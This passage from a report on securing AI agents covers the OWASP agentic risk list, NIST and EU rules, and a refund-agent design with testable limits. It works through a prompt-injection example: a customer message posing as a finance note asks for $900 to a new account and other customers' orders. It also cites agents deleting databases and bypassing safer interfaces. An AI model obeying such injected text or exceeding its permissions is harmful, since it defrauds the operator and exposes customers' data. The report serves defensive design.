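OWASP is a non-profit community known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced its list for agents in December 2025. Hundreds of people contributed, and the review board included experts from Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and the security vendor Zenity. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example for each entry:

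| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email redirects Copilot, as in EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | An agent told to clean up old records deletes valid ones |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool's output leads an agent to take unintended actions on GitHub |
| Unexpected code execution | Auto-GPT, an early agent, runs a script from an attacker's web page |
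| Memory and context poisoning | Text planted in the memory of Google's Gemini distorts later answers |
| Insecure communication between agents | A fake agent intercepts instructions |
| Cascading failures | One false alarm leads security agents to shut down a network |
| Exploitation of human trust | A confident summary persuades someone to approve a fraudulent payment |
| Rogue agents | An agent deletes the database at Replit |

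The list is broad enough that Kumar and colleagues could assign at least one entry to each of their 451 records about software agents. But most entries describe attacks, and none is specifically about acting on the wrong target, the most common root cause of real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. The Replit deletion is also a poor example of a rogue agent. A designer who accepted that label might monitor the agent for drift but leave the test and live databases connected.

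OWASP's general principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits how much it does before a person reviews its work.

### Drafts from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on several documents about agents, most of which are drafts or plans. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so both terms in the documents' titles refer to the same technology.

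In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that draws on those responses, warns that companies are repeating old mistakes, such as giving agents a person's credentials or long-lived keys that anyone who finds them can use. The PocketOS token was a credential of this kind. NIST points out that standards for short-lived, narrow credentials already exist, so companies do not have to wait for the project to finish.

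NIST also publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is preparing versions of it for particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but provides an outline only for predictive AI. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and possible defences, open for comment until 18 December.

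The most direct response to the summer's intrusions is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit companies that deploy them. One is to verify and strengthen containment after an incident, before restarting agents. OpenAI's failed repair in July shows why this is needed.

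These agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that bypass its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. They exclude harm caused mainly by prompt injection. The definition therefore covers some of the accidents that OWASP's list neglects. It also includes accidental misuse of a configuration error, so a company could count such an event as a control incident even if the agent had a valid credential.

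### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on manufacturers of "products with digital elements", such as smartwatches and apps. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the duty to report security problems took effect on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or that a severe incident has affected a product's security. A full notification follows within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

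Heaton (2026) notes in *The EU clock that starts on Friday* that most of the Act's other rules apply only from December 2027, and that the reporting duty does not cover hosted services or software sold as a service. On this reading, the duty could cover a coding agent that people install on their computers but not a support agent that runs entirely on a company's servers. A vulnerability such as EchoLeak would trigger the duty only if attackers were exploiting it, and an accidental deletion might not count as a security incident.

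The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably not count as a high-risk system, so the Act's logging and reporting duties would not apply to it.

| Document | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | December 2025 | No |
| Five Eyes guidance | May 2026 | No |
| NIST identity project | Proposed February 2026 | No |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Planned | No |
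| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | October 2026 | No |
| NIST classification of attacks | Draft, November 2026 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | From 11 September 2026 | Yes, for manufacturers of covered products |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other rules | From December 2027 | Yes, for covered products |
| AI Act, logs and serious incidents | In stages | Yes, for high-risk systems |

A customer can still make any of the voluntary documents binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

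### Requirements for a refund agent

Fidelis Security, a security vendor, illustrates tool misuse with a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds because its token allows it. Removing the extra permission fixes this. An agent whose job includes refunds is harder to secure because it needs some permission to move money.

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week, 800 of them for $100 or less. It wants an agent to read customers' messages, look up their accounts and issue the refunds. All figures for the shop are invented.

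The designers first list the agent's authority. In the quickest version, the shop gives the agent the payment key that its finance staff use, a login to the whole customer database and a tool that can email anyone. The key can refund any payment and send money to a new bank account. The job requires only refunds to the card that paid, access to one customer's records at a time, and replies to that customer.

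The designers next identify the untrusted inputs, which include customers' messages and attachments and the courier's comments. The names and delivery notes in the shop's own database are also untrusted, because customers typed them. The designers can rely on the amount each customer paid, because it comes from the payment service.

Two actions are hard or impossible to reverse. The shop can ask a customer to return a refund but may not get the money back, and nobody can make another customer's address private again once a reply has revealed it.

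A testable requirement sets a limit, identifies the component that enforces it and describes a request that must fail. "Refund customers only what they are owed" is a poor requirement because no program can reliably determine what a customer is owed.

| Requirement | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds what the customer paid, less earlier refunds | Rule in the payment service | Request $50 on a $45 order |
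| Money returns only to the original card | Credential that cannot pay new accounts | Request a transfer to a new account |
| Refunds above $100 need approval | Payment service waits for a staff member's credential | Request $101 without approval |
| Refunds without approval total at most $2,000 a day | Running total in the payment service | Request $20 after $1,990 |
| Staff can cancel a refund for 24 hours | Delay in the payment service | Cancel after 23 hours and check that no money leaves |
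| The agent reads only the logged-in customer's account | Access token for that customer alone | Request another customer's order |
| Replies go only to that customer | Mail tool with no field for a recipient | Try to add an outside address |
| Withdrawing permission stops the next call | Permission check at every call, using the agent's own identity | Withdraw permission during a conversation |
| The agent cannot change its logs | Separate logging service | Try to delete an entry |

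If the payment provider doesn't offer such rules, the shop can write a small program that holds the payment key and passes on only requests that follow them. The agent's computer must hold no other payment credential, or the agent could bypass the program, as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer interfaces.

The limits on accounts and replies also break the lethal trifecta, because the agent can send a customer's data only to that customer.

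### A mistake and an attack

A customer has bought a $45 kettle and a $620 coffee machine in one order. She writes that the kettle arrived broken. The agent finds the right order but requests a refund for the full $665.

In the quick version, the payment service sends the money, and the shop has refunded $620 too much. In the designed version, the request passes the first rule, because the customer did pay $665, but stops at the $100 limit. A staff member sees the message beside the two items and reduces the refund to $45.

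The limit would not catch every such mistake. If the second item had been a $40 toaster, the agent could have refunded the full $85 without approval, and the shop would have lost $40 unless somebody noticed within 24 hours.

The hostile message comes from a customer who bought a $30 phone case. The customer complains about a scratch and ends with a paragraph that looks like a note from the shop's finance department. According to the note, the department has approved $900 in compensation, the agent should send it to a new bank account because the card has expired, and the reply should include the last 20 orders for an audit.

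In the quick version, if the model follows the note, the attacker receives $900 and the details of other customers' orders. In the designed version, the same model may be just as easy to fool, but its requests fail. Its credential does not allow payments to a new account, the payment service rejects a $900 refund on a $30 order, and the database returns only the attacker's own purchases. The most the attacker can get from that order is an undeserved refund of $30.

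An attacker can do better with ordinary lies. Someone with many accounts could order goods for $95 each and claim that none arrived. The agent could approve 21 of these claims in a day, worth $1,995, before the daily cap stopped the next one. No message would contain a hidden instruction for a filter to find. The 24-hour delay gives staff a chance to notice 21 similar claims, and the cap limits how much the shop can lose if they don't. Over a three-day weekend with nobody checking, the agent could issue at most $6,000 in refunds without approval.

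### What the design costs

NIST attributes weak early deployments partly to pressure on companies to show a return on their AI spending, and the agent with security designed in takes longer to pay off. If staff spend three minutes on each request, 1,000 requests a week take 50 hours. With the $100 limit, staff still review 200 of them, which takes 10 hours, so the agent saves up to 40 hours a week. A staged launch might begin with four weeks in which the agent only drafts refunds and staff check each one. If checking takes as long as doing the work themselves, the shop gives up the 160 hours it could have saved, and its engineers also spend time building and testing the controls.

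A lower limit catches more mistakes but saves less work. If half of all requests are for more than $50, a $50 limit would send 500 requests a week to staff, who would need 25 hours to review them.

The agent also completes fewer tasks. It cannot help a customer whose card has been closed, or someone who wants to return a gift but has no access to the buyer's account, so staff have to handle these legitimate requests. A busy day or a wave of false claims could also use up the daily cap and leave genuine customers waiting.

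Approvals lose their value when people stop reading the requests. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. If a reviewer at the shop sees 200 larger refund requests each week and one in 100 is wrong, only about two will be mistakes, and the reviewer may well start approving them all. The approval screen can help by showing the customer's message and the price of each item from the shop's records. In Sotiropoulos's example of a fraudulent payment, the person relied on the agent's claim that it had checked the policy requirements.

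The requirements can also miss attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose the shop later lets the agent send gift vouchers to unhappy customers. The vouchers come from a different system, so none of the payment limits would stop a customer from talking the agent into a $500 voucher. The agent has gained authority after launch, as Hardy's compiler did. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration errors and vulnerabilities. The shop therefore also needs logs and a quick way to stop the agent when something unexpected happens, which is close to what Grossman recommends.

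### Which requirements can wait

The shop could add the payment limits and the 24-hour delay to a running agent with fairly little work, because they belong in the payment service. The agent's program needs only a small change to recognise a refused or delayed refund. Without it, the agent might tell a customer that a blocked refund is on its way. Giving each reply a fixed recipient is also a small change to one tool.

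Replacing the finance department's key takes more care. If other programs use the same key, removing its permission to pay new accounts could stop the shop from paying its suppliers. The shop should instead create a narrower key for the agent and block the agent's access to the old one. Giving the agent its own identity is easy if there is only one agent, but if a dozen share a login, engineers first have to find out what access each one needs.

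Limiting the agent to one customer's account could force a partial rebuild. The access token requires the customer to log in, so it works for messages sent through the shop's website. Ordinary email has no login, and a sender's address is easy to fake. If the shop built its support around email, it would have to move refund requests to the website or build another way to verify customers. It would then have to replace every database search that assumes access to all accounts.

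The table omits a stricter requirement, that text from a customer must never influence which tools the agent calls. Meeting it would require a design like CaMeL, and switching to one later would mean rebuilding the agent, which would probably then be unable to do some of its tasks. The shop can reasonably launch without this requirement because the payment limits keep the likely losses small. If the shop later wants the agent to refund $5,000 orders without approval, those limits will no longer be enough, and it may have to rebuild the agent.
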